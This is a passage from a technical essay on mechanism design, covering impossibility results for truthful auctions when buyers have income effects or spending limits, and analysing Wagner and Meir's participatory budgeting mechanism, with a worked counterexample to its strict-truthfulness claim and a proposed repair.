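These results depend on each buyer wanting only one object. Kazumura and Serizawa (2015), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi demand preferences*, start with all the preferences of buyers who want one object and add a single preference for which a second object is always an improvement. They show that for this larger set of preferences, if there are more buyers than objects, no mechanism can be truthful, efficient and individually rational without paying losers.

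An example with two stalls, A and B, and three buyers shows how their proof works. Ruth is now quasi-linear and values each stall at 100 dollars and both together at 200. Omar and Ines each want only one stall. Ines is quasi-linear and would pay up to 50 for A or 80 for B. Omar has a very strong *negative income effect*, which means he will pay less for an object when he is better off. He would pay up to 250 for A or 90 for B, but if he had B for free, he would give it up for only 9 dollars. He also prefers buying B for 80 to getting A for free.

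If Ruth pretended to want only one stall, the minimum-price mechanism would be the only one with the required properties. It would let her have A for at most 50 dollars, and B for no less than 80. Truthfulness means that she can also choose between these offers when she reports her real preferences. Three possibilities remain:

- If she gets nothing or only B, she would rather have A for 50 or less, and can get it by lying.
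- If she gets only A, then Omar or Ines has B and would give it up for at most 90 dollars. Ruth would pay 100 for it, so the result is inefficient.
- If she gets both, Omar has nothing and would pay 250 for A, which Ruth would sell for 100. This is inefficient too.

Omar's preferences are bizarre, and this proof would not apply if the seller could rule out buyers like him. But Brian Baisa proved a similar impossibility in 2020, under slightly different conditions, for identical units when buyers want several of them. One way to avoid these impossibilities is to accept less efficiency. As Kazumura and colleagues (2026) report, Hiroki Shinozaki and Serizawa propose that the seller divide the objects into bundles, allow each buyer at most one bundle, and use the minimum-price equilibrium for the bundles.

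### Acceptable and unacceptable bundles

Some buyers need several objects but only sort bundles into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a firm that wants to send data across a network may accept any set of links that connects its two offices and have no use for other sets. Malik and Mishra show that VCG with willingness to pay in place of value is always truthful for buyers with these two-group preferences. VCG gives such a buyer what she wants, which is the cheapest acceptable bundle, provided it costs no more than she is willing to pay.

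Efficiency is less certain. Suppose a city sells two identical permits. Ines needs both and would pay up to 39 dollars for the pair, while Ruth and Omar need one each and would each pay up to 20. Ruth and Omar win, and each pays 19 dollars, which is Ines's 39 minus the other winner's 20. Together they pay 38 dollars, one less than Ines would have paid. In the sale of the painting, the winner paid exactly the best losing offer, so any gain from buying was enough to make her refuse to resell at that price. Here the outcome is efficient only if Ruth and Omar would together ask at least 39 dollars to give up their permits.

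If Ruth and Omar have quasi-linear utility, each asks 20 dollars to give up a permit, and Ines will not pay 40 for both. In an example by Malik and Mishra, rescaled here, the winners have negative income effects and would each accept 19.25. Ines could then buy both permits for 38.50 and come out 50 cents ahead, so the auction's result was inefficient. With positive income effects, the winners each ask more than 20, so no such trade is possible. This is why the mechanism is efficient when no buyer has a negative income effect. If negative income effects are possible, no other mechanism can guarantee efficiency either, as long as there are at least three buyers and two objects. Negative income effects seem less common than positive ones, since having to borrow creates a positive income effect, as it did for Ruth and the painting.

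Positive income effects cause another problem when a buyer values some acceptable objects more than others. Suppose two different permits, a and b, are for sale. Ines would pay 50 dollars for both and nothing for one. Ruth and Omar would each pay 30 for a or 40 for b, and no more than 40 for both. VCG gives Ruth and Omar one permit each. Suppose Ruth gets a for 10 dollars. If she claims that only b is acceptable, she gets b for 20. She is indifferent between a at 30 and b at 40, so if she were quasi-linear she would also be indifferent between a at 10 and b at 20. But with a positive income effect, lowering both prices by 20 dollars makes her prefer b, the more expensive permit, so she lies. If even one type much like Ruth's is possible, Malik and Mishra's impossibility result holds again, given at least four buyers, or three if there are only two objects.

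### Private spending limits

A buyer with a hard spending limit cannot pay more than a certain amount, even by borrowing. Most of the theorems above exclude her because they assume that a large enough payment can always offset the advantage of a better object, whereas she may prefer that object at every price she can pay. Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan proved in 2012 that if the limits are private and several identical units are for sale, no deterministic mechanism is truthful, efficient and individually rational without subsidy. A buyer may, for example, exaggerate her limit to make a rival pay more for his first unit, which leaves him less to bid for the second. The impossibility can remain even when the limits are public. Malik and Mishra cite a result by Lavi and May that if two bidders compete for two units that can be worth more together than separately, the impossibility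 holds unless their limits are equal.

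## How a vote on a budget and a tax reveals the trade-off

A bidder can usually say what she would pay for a painting, but a resident may be unable to put a dollar value on a town budget. Wagner and Meir instead ask each voter only for her preferred budget, together with the tax that everyone would have to pay for it. The organiser uses this ballot to work out how she weighs public spending against her own money.

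The intended application is participatory budgeting, in which the residents of a town vote on part of its spending. Shops that share the cost of parking and security could use the same ballot, as could a community whose members contribute hours of work instead of money.

### The model

A town has $n$ voters, $m$ public goods and an initial budget of $B_0$ dollars. The outcome consists of a tax $t$, which is the same for every voter, and a split $x$, which gives each good $j$ a share $x_j$ of the money. All $n$ voters pay the tax, so the town can spend $B_0 + nt$, of which good $j$ gets $X_j = x_j(B_0 + nt)$. The tax can be negative, in which case the town hands out part of the initial budget in cash. Wagner and Meir illustrate the ballot with three voters and an initial budget of 100:

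| | Tax per head | Total budget | Education | Parks | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter a | 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Voter b | 20 | 160 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Voter c | −20 | 40 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Voters b and c want the same split, but b would pay 20 for a larger budget and c would rather have 20 back.

Voter $i$'s utility is

$$u_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\theta_j(X_j) - a_{if}\, f(t + p_i).$$

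The function $\theta_j$ gives the benefit of spending on good $j$. The benefit always rises with spending, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The function $f$ gives the harm from losing money. It applies to everything the town takes from her, which is the tax $t$ plus any *incentive payment* $p_i$. The tax funds the budget, and the organiser charges the incentive payment only to keep reports honest.

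The organiser knows all these functions, which are the same for every voter. Only the coefficients are private, and they make up the voter's type. The numbers $a_{ij}$, which add up to 1, measure how much she cares about each good. The *trade-off coefficient* $a_{if}$ is positive and measures how much weight she gives to losing money relative to public spending.

Making the $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 only fixes the scale, since doubling all of a voter's coefficients, including $a_{if}$, would change none of her choices. Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017) point out in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* that no method based on people's choices can recover the scale of their utility. A voter with a high trade-off coefficient may therefore be short of money or get little out of public services, and it is impossible to tell which from her ballot.

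The shape of $f$ comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. People judge outcomes relative to their current position, so $f(0) = 0$. Each further dollar lost or gained matters less to them than the one before. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula in which losing $z$ dollars does harm of $\lambda z^r$ and gaining $z$ dollars is worth $z^q$, where $\lambda$ is positive and both exponents lie between 0 and 1.

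This suits a tax because a tax is a loss from the voter's present position, and experimenters have already estimated such functions. It is less suitable for a voter with little cash. Ruth the borrower minded each dollar more, not less, once her savings ran out, and a high tax could put a resident in her position. The method below would also work with that shape if the organiser knew it and it was the same for everyone.

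### Reading a type from a ballot

Suppose a voter's favourite budget spends something on good $j$, and consider raising the tax by a cent and spending the proceeds on that good. She pays one cent, but so does everyone else, so the good gets $n$ cents. Her benefit rises at a rate of $n\,a_{ij}\,\theta_j'(X_j)$ per unit of tax, where $\theta_j'$ is the slope of $\theta_j$, and the harm to her rises at a rate of $a_{if}\,f'(t)$. If the benefit rose faster, she would have asked for a higher tax. If the harm rose faster, she would have asked for a lower tax and less of good $j$. At her favourite budget the two rates must be equal, so

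$$\frac{n\,\theta_j'(X_j)}{f'(t)} = \frac{a_{if}}{a_{ij}}.$$

Everything on the left is on her ballot or known to the organiser. There is one such equation for each good she funds. If she funds them all, the rule that the $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 supplies the last equation, and the solution is

$$a_{if} = \frac{n}{f'(t)\,\sum_j 1/\theta_j'(X_j)}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{a_{if}\,f'(t)}{n\,\theta_j'(X_j)}.$$

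Wagner and Meir also need every voter to have a favourite. They assume that the benefits of spending flatten out faster than $f$ does, because otherwise a voter might want ever higher taxes. They also assume that every voter wants at least some public spending. A voter may still have two equally good favourites, but either one implies the same type.

*Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, a shorter version of their paper, works through an example with three voters, no initial budget and two goods, here called schools and parks. The benefit of spending $X$ dollars on either good is the natural logarithm $\ln X$, and the harm from losing $z$ dollars is $\sqrt z$. Voter 1 asks for a tax of 6.25 dollars from each voter, which raises 18.75 dollars, with 70 percent (13.125 dollars) going to schools and 30 percent (5.625 dollars) to parks.

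The slope of $\ln X$ is $1/X$, and the slope of $\sqrt t$ at 6.25 is 0.2. For schools, the left side of the equation is $3/(13.125 \times 0.2)$, or about 1.14, so $a_{11} = 0.875\,a_{1f}$. For parks, it is about 2.67, so $a_{12} = 0.375\,a_{1f}$. The two coefficients must sum to 1, so $1.25\,a_{1f} = 1$, which gives $a_{1f} = 0.8$, $a_{11} = 0.7$ and $a_{12} = 0.3$. Some of Wagner and Meir's displayed formulas omit the factor $n$. Without it, the trade-off coefficient would be about 0.27, as if voter 1 had to pay for the whole increase in spending herself.

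With these functions, the solution has a simple form for every voter. Her coefficient for each good is the share of the budget she gives it, and her trade-off coefficient is $2/\sqrt t$. The other two ballots then give the remaining types:

| | Tax | Schools | Parks | Coefficient for schools | Coefficient for parks | Trade-off coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 6.25 | 13.125 | 5.625 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
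| Voter 2 | 2.37 | 0 | 7.10 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Goods that a voter leaves unfunded

Voter 2 wants nothing spent on schools, and the organiser concludes that schools are worth nothing to her. This inference is safe with logarithmic benefits, because the first cent spent on a good then brings an enormous benefit to anyone who cares about it at all. With other benefit functions, a voter may want nothing spent on a good she values, just because it isn't worth the tax.

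Suppose the benefit of spending $X$ dollars is $\ln(1+X)$ instead, and a voter asks for a tax of 4 dollars with all 12 dollars going to schools. The organiser can infer only that her coefficient for parks is somewhere between 0 and about 0.07. Wagner and Meir then have the organiser ask a follow-up question, namely how much extra tax $\tau$ she would pay, at most, to have a given amount $\chi$ spent on parks. Her answer makes the benefit equal to the harm:

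$$a_{ij}\big[\theta_j(\chi) - \theta_j(0)\big] = a_{if}\big[f(t+\tau) - f(t)\big].$$

If she would pay 20 cents for 3 dollars' worth of parks, her coefficients are about 0.97 for schools, 0.03 for parks and 0.89 for money. The 20 cents is what the parks are worth to her and need not cover their cost. In a real budget, 3 dollars for parks would add 1 dollar to each voter's tax, which is why she left parks out.

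Voters would find it tedious to answer many such questions. Wagner and Meir expect few to be necessary, since voters who divide money among whole departments, such as education or infrastructure, are unlikely to leave any of them unfunded.

### What the trade-off coefficient is for

At her favourite budget, voter 1's utility is about 0.32 without an incentive payment. This 0.32 is not an amount of money, so it would be a mistake to subtract a payment of 1 dollar from it and get −0.68. If the town kept its accounts in cents, her trade-off coefficient would be 0.08 instead of 0.8, and her utility would be about 4.93. The utility of every budget would rise by the same 4.61, so her choices would not change. But the same payment would now be 100, and subtracting it would give about −95.

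The formula for $u_i$ shows how much a payment lowers a voter's utility. Taking one more dollar from voter 1 on top of her tax of 6.25 dollars lowers her utility by $0.8(\sqrt{7.25} - \sqrt{6.25})$, or about 0.15, whichever unit the town uses for its accounts. If her tax were 4 dollars, the same payment would lower her utility by about 0.19. The harm from a payment therefore depends on the outcome, even when she likes two outcomes equally. Her preferences are not parallel, so her willingness to pay cannot be used as a measure of value. The theorems that rule out every truthful mechanism except dictatorship do not apply, because the organiser knows the form of her preferences.

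To compute the cost of a payment, the organiser needs the trade-off coefficient, and a vote on the split alone would not reveal it. With a fixed budget, a voter can only move money from one good to another. At her favourite split, the last dollar must be worth the same to her in each good she funds, so

$$a_{ij}\,\theta_j'(X_j) = a_{ik}\,\theta_k'(X_k)$$

for any two of them. These equations determine the $a_{ij}$ but do not contain $a_{if}$. In the three-voter example, everyone who wants a 70/30 split has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, but her trade-off coefficient could be any positive number. A voter with a coefficient of 2 would want a tax of 1 dollar, voter 1 wants 6.25, and a voter with a coefficient of 0.4 would want 25. They differ only in the tax they ask for, which is why the tax has to be on the ballot.

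### Ballots scored by distance

Most research on voting over budgets instead keeps the total fixed and assumes that a voter judges every split by its distance from her ideal one. The usual measure is the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each good's share. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains*, note how common this assumption is, and Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, still use it for budgets that come in whole units.

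The advantage of distance is that it allows truthful mechanisms without payments. With two goods, for example, the town can take the median of the shares that voters want for schools. A voter who wants more than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more. With three or more goods, the medians may not add up to the whole budget, but there are ways to adjust them. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues report that choosing the split with the smallest total $\ell_1$ distance from the ballots is truthful if the mechanism breaks ties in the right way.

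But it is truthful only for voters who judge a split by its distance from their ideal. Wagner and Meir describe a parent whose ideal split is 60 percent for education, 30 for parks and 10 for transport, which she rarely uses. Splits of 70/20/10 and 60/20/20 are both 20 percentage points from her ideal, so they are equally good by the $\ell_1$ measure. But she might well prefer the first, because it spends the money taken from parks on her children's schools instead of on buses. Logarithmic benefits with coefficients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 also rank the first split higher.

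Wagner and Meir add that it is easy to construct cases where such a voter gains by lying. Here is one, with two other voters:

| Percent of the budget | Education | Parks | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Another voter | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| A third voter | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Median | 60 | 20 | 10 |

The medians add up to 90 percent. Several ways of assigning the remaining 10 percent give the same total distance, so the mechanism breaks the tie by adding to the smallest share first, which gives 60/20/20. If the parent votes for 70/20/10 instead, the medians become 70, 20 and 10, which add up to 100, and she gets the split she voted for. By the $\ell_1$ measure she has gained nothing, but her children's schools get another tenth of the budget.

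Brandt and colleagues also see shortcomings in $\ell_1$ distance, and propose defining a voter's utility as the smallest ratio, across all goods, between what a good gets and what she wanted it to get. This allows a mechanism that is truthful, efficient and fair, again without payments. But this utility still treats the parent as indifferent between the two splits, because parks get two thirds of their ideal share in both.

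*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) tested such assumptions on members of an Israeli internet panel. Participants gave their ideal split of a fixed budget, then chose between pairs of other splits that two theories ranked differently. One theory used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With a fixed budget, it ranks splits exactly as logarithmic benefits do. In a poll comparing it with $\ell_1$ distance, all ten choices matched the divergence for 13 of the 68 participants and matched $\ell_1$ for only one.

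This supports logarithms more than distance, but the other 54 participants did not fully follow either theory. Amster and colleagues had deliberately picked pairs on which the theories disagreed strongly. The results also depended on the setting. In a poll about a national budget with three ministries, more of the consistent participants followed the logarithmic ranking than $\ell_2$ distance (ordinary straight-line distance). Participatory budgets are usually municipal, however, and in a municipal version of the poll more of them followed $\ell_2$ distance.

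### If the organiser assumes the wrong functions

Wagner and Meir concede that the obvious weakness of their model is that the organiser must specify $\theta_j$ and $f$, though voters need not know them. They argue that almost any increasing functions with diminishing returns are probably closer to the truth than distance-based or linear utilities. Even if that is true, the organiser cannot use the ballots to check how close her functions are. A ballot contains $m$ independent numbers (the tax and all but one of the shares), and a type also has $m$ free coefficients. In the three-voter example, every ballot with a positive tax fits exactly one type, so no ballot could show that the logarithm or the square root was wrong.

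Suppose that voter 1's harm from losing $z$ dollars is really $z$, not $\sqrt z$, and that her trade-off coefficient is 0.16. She still favours a tax of 6.25 dollars and a 70/30 split, so she casts the same ballot, and the organiser wrongly concludes that her coefficient is 0.8. The mistake matters whenever the outcome is not her favourite. Given a choice between taxes of 2 and 15 dollars with the same split, she would choose 2, but the organiser would expect her to choose 15. Asking her about such a pair could expose the error, but Wagner and Meir's ballot includes no such question.

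In the same example, $f$ could differ between voters. One resident's $f$ could be the square root, with a coefficient of 0.8, and her neighbour's the straight line, with a coefficient of 0.16. They would cast identical ballots, so the organiser would treat them as the same type. As with Ruth the borrower, the organiser can handle an unknown slope in $f$ but not an unknown curvature.

An error in $\theta_j$ distorts how much the voter seems to care about each good. If the benefit of spending grew with the fourth root of the amount instead of its logarithm, voter 1's 70/30 split would imply coefficients of about 0.65 and 0.35. The functions may also differ between goods. Amster and colleagues asked 31 people who gave two ministries the same share in their ideal budget which of the two should gain at the other's expense. They asked each person ten times, and 13 people favoured the same ministry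 every time. If $\theta_j$ were the same for both ministries, as it is for schools and parks in the example, all 31 would be indifferent and their answers would look random.

Some evidence supports adding up separate benefits. Garg and colleagues had about 2,000 online workers adjust the US federal budget, including income tax, one after another. In one version, each worker could change every item by up to a fixed amount. Groups that started from different budgets all ended up at nearly the same one, as theory predicts if people judge each item separately. Wagner and Meir take this as possible evidence for their model over one based on distance. But it can only be weak evidence against $\ell_1$ distance, which is also a sum of separate terms, one for each item.

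The experiment by Garg and colleagues also suggests that many people have no sharp favourite, since voters were indifferent over wide ranges, perhaps especially for items they cared less about. In the three-voter example, such indifference would make the trade-off coefficient imprecise. Cutting the tax from 6.25 to 4 dollars would bother voter 1 only about as much as an extra charge of 29 cents. If she doesn't notice the difference and votes for 4, the organiser will estimate her coefficient as 1 instead of 0.8. People also like round numbers. The most common ideal budget among Amster and colleagues' participants was 40/30/30, followed by 50/25/25.

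Asking people directly how much they care about money would be simpler, but it seems to be no more reliable. Garg and colleagues asked some workers to rate the importance of each item and of the deficit from 0 to 10, and found that the design of the screen biased the answers. It could also bias the ideal budgets that people report on Wagner and Meir's ballot.

### Sincere votes

All of this assumes that each ballot shows the budget the voter likes best. The equations turn a sincere vote into a type, but they give nobody a reason to vote sincerely. Suppose the town averages the three proposed taxes. If everyone is sincere, the tax is about 4.21 dollars, which is below the 6.25 dollars voter 1 wants. If she votes for 12.38 instead, the average rises to 6.25. The organiser would then read a trade-off coefficient of about 0.57 from her ballot, although the true one is 0.8. An incentive payment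 would have to make this lie unprofitable, but the organiser would have to calculate that payment with the coefficient from the same ballot.

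## Whether payments built on the revealed trade-off keep votes honest

Wagner and Meir's mechanism adds a payment meant to deter dishonest votes. The organiser infers every voter's type from the ballots and chooses the budget with the largest total utility. The organiser then charges each voter a VCG payment, converted into dollars using that voter's own trade-off coefficient. Wagner and Meir claim that any dishonest vote leaves a voter strictly worse off. The conversion undermines this claim, because a voter can lower her bill by exaggerating how much she minds paying.

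### Choosing the budget

Before any incentive payment, voter $i$'s utility from a split $x$ and a tax $t$ is

$$v_i(x,t) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\theta_j(X_j) - a_{if}\,f(t).$$

The organiser chooses the split $x^*$ and tax $t^*$ that maximize the sum of these utilities over all voters. Because the functions $\theta_j$ and $f$ are the same for everyone, this sum equals $n$ times the utility of an imaginary voter whose coefficients are the averages of everyone's. The mechanism therefore picks that voter's favourite budget. Once the organiser has the averages, choosing the budget is equally hard for any number of voters.

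In the three-voter example, the average coefficients are 0.4 for schools, 0.6 for parks and about 1.03 for money. A voter of that type wants a 40/60 split and a tax of $(2/1.03)^2$, or about 3.75 dollars. The town therefore raises 11.24 dollars and spends 4.50 on schools and 6.74 on parks. The tax is lower than the average of the three taxes on the ballots, 4.21 dollars, because the mechanism averages types rather than taxes.

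### Turning a VCG payment into dollars

The VCG payment is the loss that a voter's presence causes the others:

$$p_i = h_i - \sum_{k \neq i} v_k(x^*,t^*),$$

where $h_i$ is the most the others could have had without her. Without voter 1, the other two would have chosen a tax of 3.02 dollars and a 25/75 split, for a total utility of −0.714. With her they get −0.837, so $p_1$ is 0.123.

This is an amount of utility, and charging voter 1 12.3 cents would not have the right effect. On top of a tax of 3.75 dollars, such a charge would lower her utility by only 0.025. *Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* instead sets the incentive payment at

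$$P_i = -t^* + f^{-1}\!\left(f(t^*) + \frac{p_i}{a_{if}}\right).$$

For voter 1, the organiser divides 0.123 by 0.8, which gives 0.154. The tax already does harm of $\sqrt{3.75}$, or 1.935, on the scale of $f$, and adding 0.154 makes 2.090. A total bill of $2.090^2 = 4.37$ dollars does that much harm. Of this, 3.75 is tax, so the incentive payment is 62 cents. The same steps give the other two charges:

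| | VCG payment (utility) | Incentive payment (dollars) | Utility before it | Utility after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.123 | 0.62 | 0.076 | −0.047 |
| Voter 2 | 0.199 | 0.61 | −0.608 | −0.806 |
| Voter 3 | 0.011 | 0.04 | −0.230 | −0.241 |

Voter 2 causes the others a larger loss than voter 1 does, but pays a cent less because her trade-off coefficient is higher. Voter 3 pays little because her type is close to the average of the other two, so the budget would have been about the same without her.

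The formula leads directly to Wagner and Meir's lemma. If voter $i$ is honest, the harm from everything she pays is

$$a_{if}\,f(t^* + P_i) = a_{if}\,f(t^*) + p_i,$$

so her utility is

$$v_i(x^*,t^*) - p_i = \sum_k v_k(x^*,t^*) - h_i.$$

This is the equation at the centre of the ordinary VCG proof, although her preferences are not quasi-linear in dollars.

### The claim of strict truthfulness

In ordinary VCG a lie often makes no difference. Ruth could have reported 70 dollars for the playground instead of 60 with the same result. Wagner and Meir claim *strict* truthfulness, under which every lie leaves the voter worse off. They argue that a false ballot changes the average type and that no budget is the favourite of two different types, so it must also change the outcome. The new budget gives a smaller total at the voters' true coefficients, and they conclude from the lemma that the liar's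 utility falls with that total.

A new average guarantees a new budget only if the chosen budget funds every good. If the town spent nothing on parks, a voter could report slightly more interest in them without changing the budget. When benefits are logarithmic, every good gets funded as long as somebody cares about it.

Strict truthfulness matters when voters collude. Suppose in the vote on the vacant lot, Ruth and Ines agree to report 200 dollars each for the playground. The playground would then win even if either report were removed, so neither woman pays, and together they save 50 dollars. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Once Ines has reported 200, Ruth pays nothing whether she reports 200 or her true 60. In a strictly truthful mechanism, Ruth would do better by reporting her true value whatever Ines did, so Ines could not rely on her to keep the agreement.

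Wagner and Meir conclude that honest voting is a *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, a concept Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987. A joint lie may still benefit every member of a group, but it does not rule out this kind of equilibrium if some members would then want to abandon the lie.

Both claims appear in the abstract of the conference paper, published in 2023 in the proceedings of the Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory. Technion's *Participatory Budgeting* web page links to an open text of that paper, which has the same formula for the incentive payment as above. Wagner and Meir published a journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2026. The calculations that follow use the definitions and formula from the 2023 text but are not in their work.

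### A profitable lie

The lemma is correct for an honest voter. The proof of the theorem then uses it for a liar as well, and there it fails. The organiser doesn't know $a_{if}$ and has to divide by the coefficient she infers from the ballot. Write $a'_{if}$ for that coefficient, $(x',t')$ for the budget that results from the false ballot and $p'_i$ for the VCG payment. The liar's bill does extra harm of $p'_i/a'_{if}$ on the scale of $f$, and she weighs it by her true coefficient, so her utility is

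$$v_i(x',t') - \frac{a_{if}}{a'_{if}}\,p'_i.$$

The proof works only if the second term is $p'_i$ itself. A voter who overstates her coefficient makes the fraction smaller than 1 and so gets a discount. She is in much the same position as Mara, who named her own rate for converting hours into euros.

Suppose voter 1 asks for a tax of 4.94 dollars instead of 6.25 and keeps her 70/30 split, while the other two vote as before. The organiser then infers a trade-off coefficient of 0.9 from her ballot instead of 0.8.

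| | Honest vote | False vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tax voter 1 asks for | 6.25 | 4.94 |
| Coefficient the organiser infers | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Tax chosen | 3.75 | 3.52 |
| Spending on schools | 4.50 | 4.22 |
| Spending on parks | 6.74 | 6.33 |
| VCG payment (utility) | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| Incentive payment (dollars) | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| True utility before the incentive payment | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| True harm from the incentive payment | 0.123 | 0.099 |
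| Final utility | −0.047 | −0.038 |

The lie gives her a budget she likes less, but she saves more on the incentive payment than she loses on the budget. Her gain of about 0.009 is worth 5 cents to her, small but not negligible next to a charge of 62 cents. If the lie had cost her the full VCG payment of 0.111, as the proof assumes, she would have ended up at −0.050 and been better off telling the truth.

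To see that this is not an accident of the numbers, rewrite the liar's utility as

$$\big[v_i(x',t') - p'_i\big] + \left(1 - \frac{a_{if}}{a'_{if}}\right)p'_i.$$

The expression in square brackets is the group's true total minus $h_i$, taking the others' ballots as true, and honesty maximizes it. The other term is the discount. If the outcome changes smoothly with the ballots, a small lie lowers the bracketed expression roughly in proportion to the square of the lie, while the discount grows in proportion to the lie itself. When voter 1 overstates her coefficient by 1 percent, she loses about 0.00002 on the bracketed expression and gains 0.0012 from the discount. With the larger lie in the table, she loses 0.003 and gains 0.012. If she keeps the same split, her best lie is to ask for a tax of about 4.46 dollars, and beyond that the loss grows faster than the discount.

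Every voter whose VCG payment is above zero can therefore gain by overstating her trade-off coefficient a little. Under the Clarke rule, these are the voters whose type differs from the average of the others' types, given that the chosen budget funds every good. All three voters have some reason to ask for a lower tax than they want. Voter 2 gains about 0.02 if she asks for a tax of 1.78 dollars instead of 2.37. Voter 3 can gain less than 0.0001, because her payment is already almost zero.

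Honest voting is therefore not even an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because each of these voters gains by lying when the other two are honest. The result on coalitions also fails, since it relies on strict truthfulness.

Replacing the Clarke rule with another choice of $h_i$ doesn't help. If $p_i$ is negative, the organiser pays the voter, and she can increase that payment by understating her coefficient. To remove the incentive to misreport, $p_i$ would have to be zero for every type the voter might have. But the others' total depends on her ballot and $h_i$ cannot, so the two won't always cancel.

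### The repair

Setting the conversion rate independently of the votes, for instance by dividing everyone's VCG payment by 1, is not enough by itself to keep votes honest. Voter 1's payment would then lower her utility by $0.8\,p_1$, so she would want the organiser to maximize her own utility plus 0.8 times the others', whereas the organiser gives all three equal weight. She would now gain by asking for a higher tax than she wants.

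The organiser also has to change the total that she maximizes. Dividing all of a voter's coefficients by her trade-off coefficient changes none of her choices and leaves the coefficient on money at 1. Write

$$b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{if}}, \qquad w_i(x,t) = \sum_j b_{ij}\,\theta_j(X_j) - f(t).$$

The repaired mechanism chooses the budget $(x^*,t^*)$ that maximizes $\sum_i w_i$ and charges

$$P_i = -t^* + f^{-1}\big(f(t^*) + q_i\big), \qquad q_i = \max_{(x,t)} \sum_{k \neq i} w_k(x,t) - \sum_{k \neq i} w_k(x^*,t^*).$$

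The formula for the charge no longer contains $1/a_{if}$. Whatever a voter reports, her true utility divided by her true trade-off coefficient is now $w_i(x^*,t^*) - q_i$, where $w_i$ is calculated from her true coefficients. This is a value minus a payment, so the ordinary VCG proof applies whether or not she votes honestly. Voters are quasi-linear when the organiser measures payments by the harm they do on the common scale $f$, though not when payments are measured in dollars.

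The ballot stays the same, because the organiser can still work out each $a_{ij}$ and $a_{if}$ from a voter's favourite budget. After the division, voter 1 has coefficients of 0.875 for schools and 0.375 for parks, voter 2 has 0 and 0.77, and voter 3 has 0.5 and 0.5. The repaired rule chooses a slightly different budget, with a tax of 4.05 dollars, and charges voter 1 an incentive payment of 59 cents. Her utility is 0.041 if she is honest and 0.035 if she tells the lie that was profitable above, asking for a tax of 4.94 dollars.

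The repaired mechanism is also strictly truthful if the chosen budget funds every good. The equations that recover a voter's type from her favourite budget also apply to the group's total, and they give

$$\sum_i b_{ij} = \frac{f'(t^*)}{\theta_j'(X_j)}.$$

Each possible budget therefore corresponds to one set of totals. A false ballot changes at least one $b_{ij}$, which changes a total and so changes the budget. The new budget cannot maximize the true sum, so the voter who lied is worse off. Wagner and Meir's argument about coalitions then applies to the repaired mechanism.

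Some groups may not want an equal tax. For example, countries sharing the cost of an environmental project might agree that richer ones pay more. If member $i$ pays $\omega_i t$, where everyone knows $\omega_i$ in advance, the organiser replaces $f(t)$ with $f(\omega_i t)$ in that member's utility and subtracts $\omega_i t^*$ instead of $t^*$ in the charge. The proof is otherwise the same.

*Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* also lets the organiser favour certain budgets. In the repaired mechanism, she can do this by adding a bonus to their totals, like the bonuses in Roberts' theorem. She must set the bonus before anyone votes and include it when she calculates the charges.

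In all these versions, as when the charge is slower service, $f$ must be able to reach the level of harm the charge is meant to cause. The square root always can, because it grows without limit.

### Why new charges alone are not enough

In the logarithmic example with two or more goods, Wagner and Meir's original rule for choosing the budget is not truthful, whatever charges the town uses.

The simplest proof uses two people who hardly mind paying. Keep the ballots of voters 2 and 3, and suppose that voter 1's place might belong to either Ada or Bea. Ada has coefficients of 1 for schools, 0 for parks and 0.05 for money. Bea's are 6/7, 1/7 and 1/35. The table divides each woman's coefficients by her trade-off coefficient and gives the spending that the original rule chooses if she is honest:

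| | Schools coefficient | Parks coefficient | Spending on schools | Spending on parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 | 0 | 9.78 | 9.78 |
| Bea | 30 | 5 | 9.01 | 10.91 |

Bea cares more than Ada about both goods relative to money, yet her vote gets less for schools. The original rule makes the coefficients for the goods add up to 1, so Bea's interest in parks reduces the weight of her interest in schools.

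Each woman's bill is the total of her tax and incentive payment, measured on the scale of $f$. If Ada votes as Bea would, she loses 0.082 in the logarithm of school spending, which she multiplies by 20, for a loss of 1.64. To keep her vote honest, her bill can therefore be at most 1.64 above Bea's. If Bea votes as Ada would, she gains 30 times 0.082 from schools and loses 5 times 0.109 from parks, for a net gain of 1.91. To keep Bea's vote honest, Ada's bill must therefore be at least 1.91 above Bea's, so no pair of bills keeps both votes honest.

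The same conflict arises among voters who are all very similar to voter 1, so it remains even if a town reasonably assumes it has no residents as extreme as Ada and Bea, whose favourite taxes are 1,600 and 4,900 dollars. Showing this takes some calculus.

Fix the other ballots again, and write $b_1$ and $b_2$ for a voter's schools and parks coefficients after the division by $a_{if}$. Her utility, also divided by $a_{if}$, is

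$$b_1 \ln X_1 + b_2 \ln X_2 - z,$$

where $z$ is her whole bill on the scale of $f$. Let $U(b_1,b_2)$ be the utility she gets by voting honestly. If honesty is always best, a tiny change in her vote gains her nothing to first order. When $b_1$ rises slightly, $U$ therefore rises only because she now values the same school spending more, and it does so at a rate of $\ln X_1$. When $b_2$ rises, $U$ rises at a rate of $\ln X_2$.

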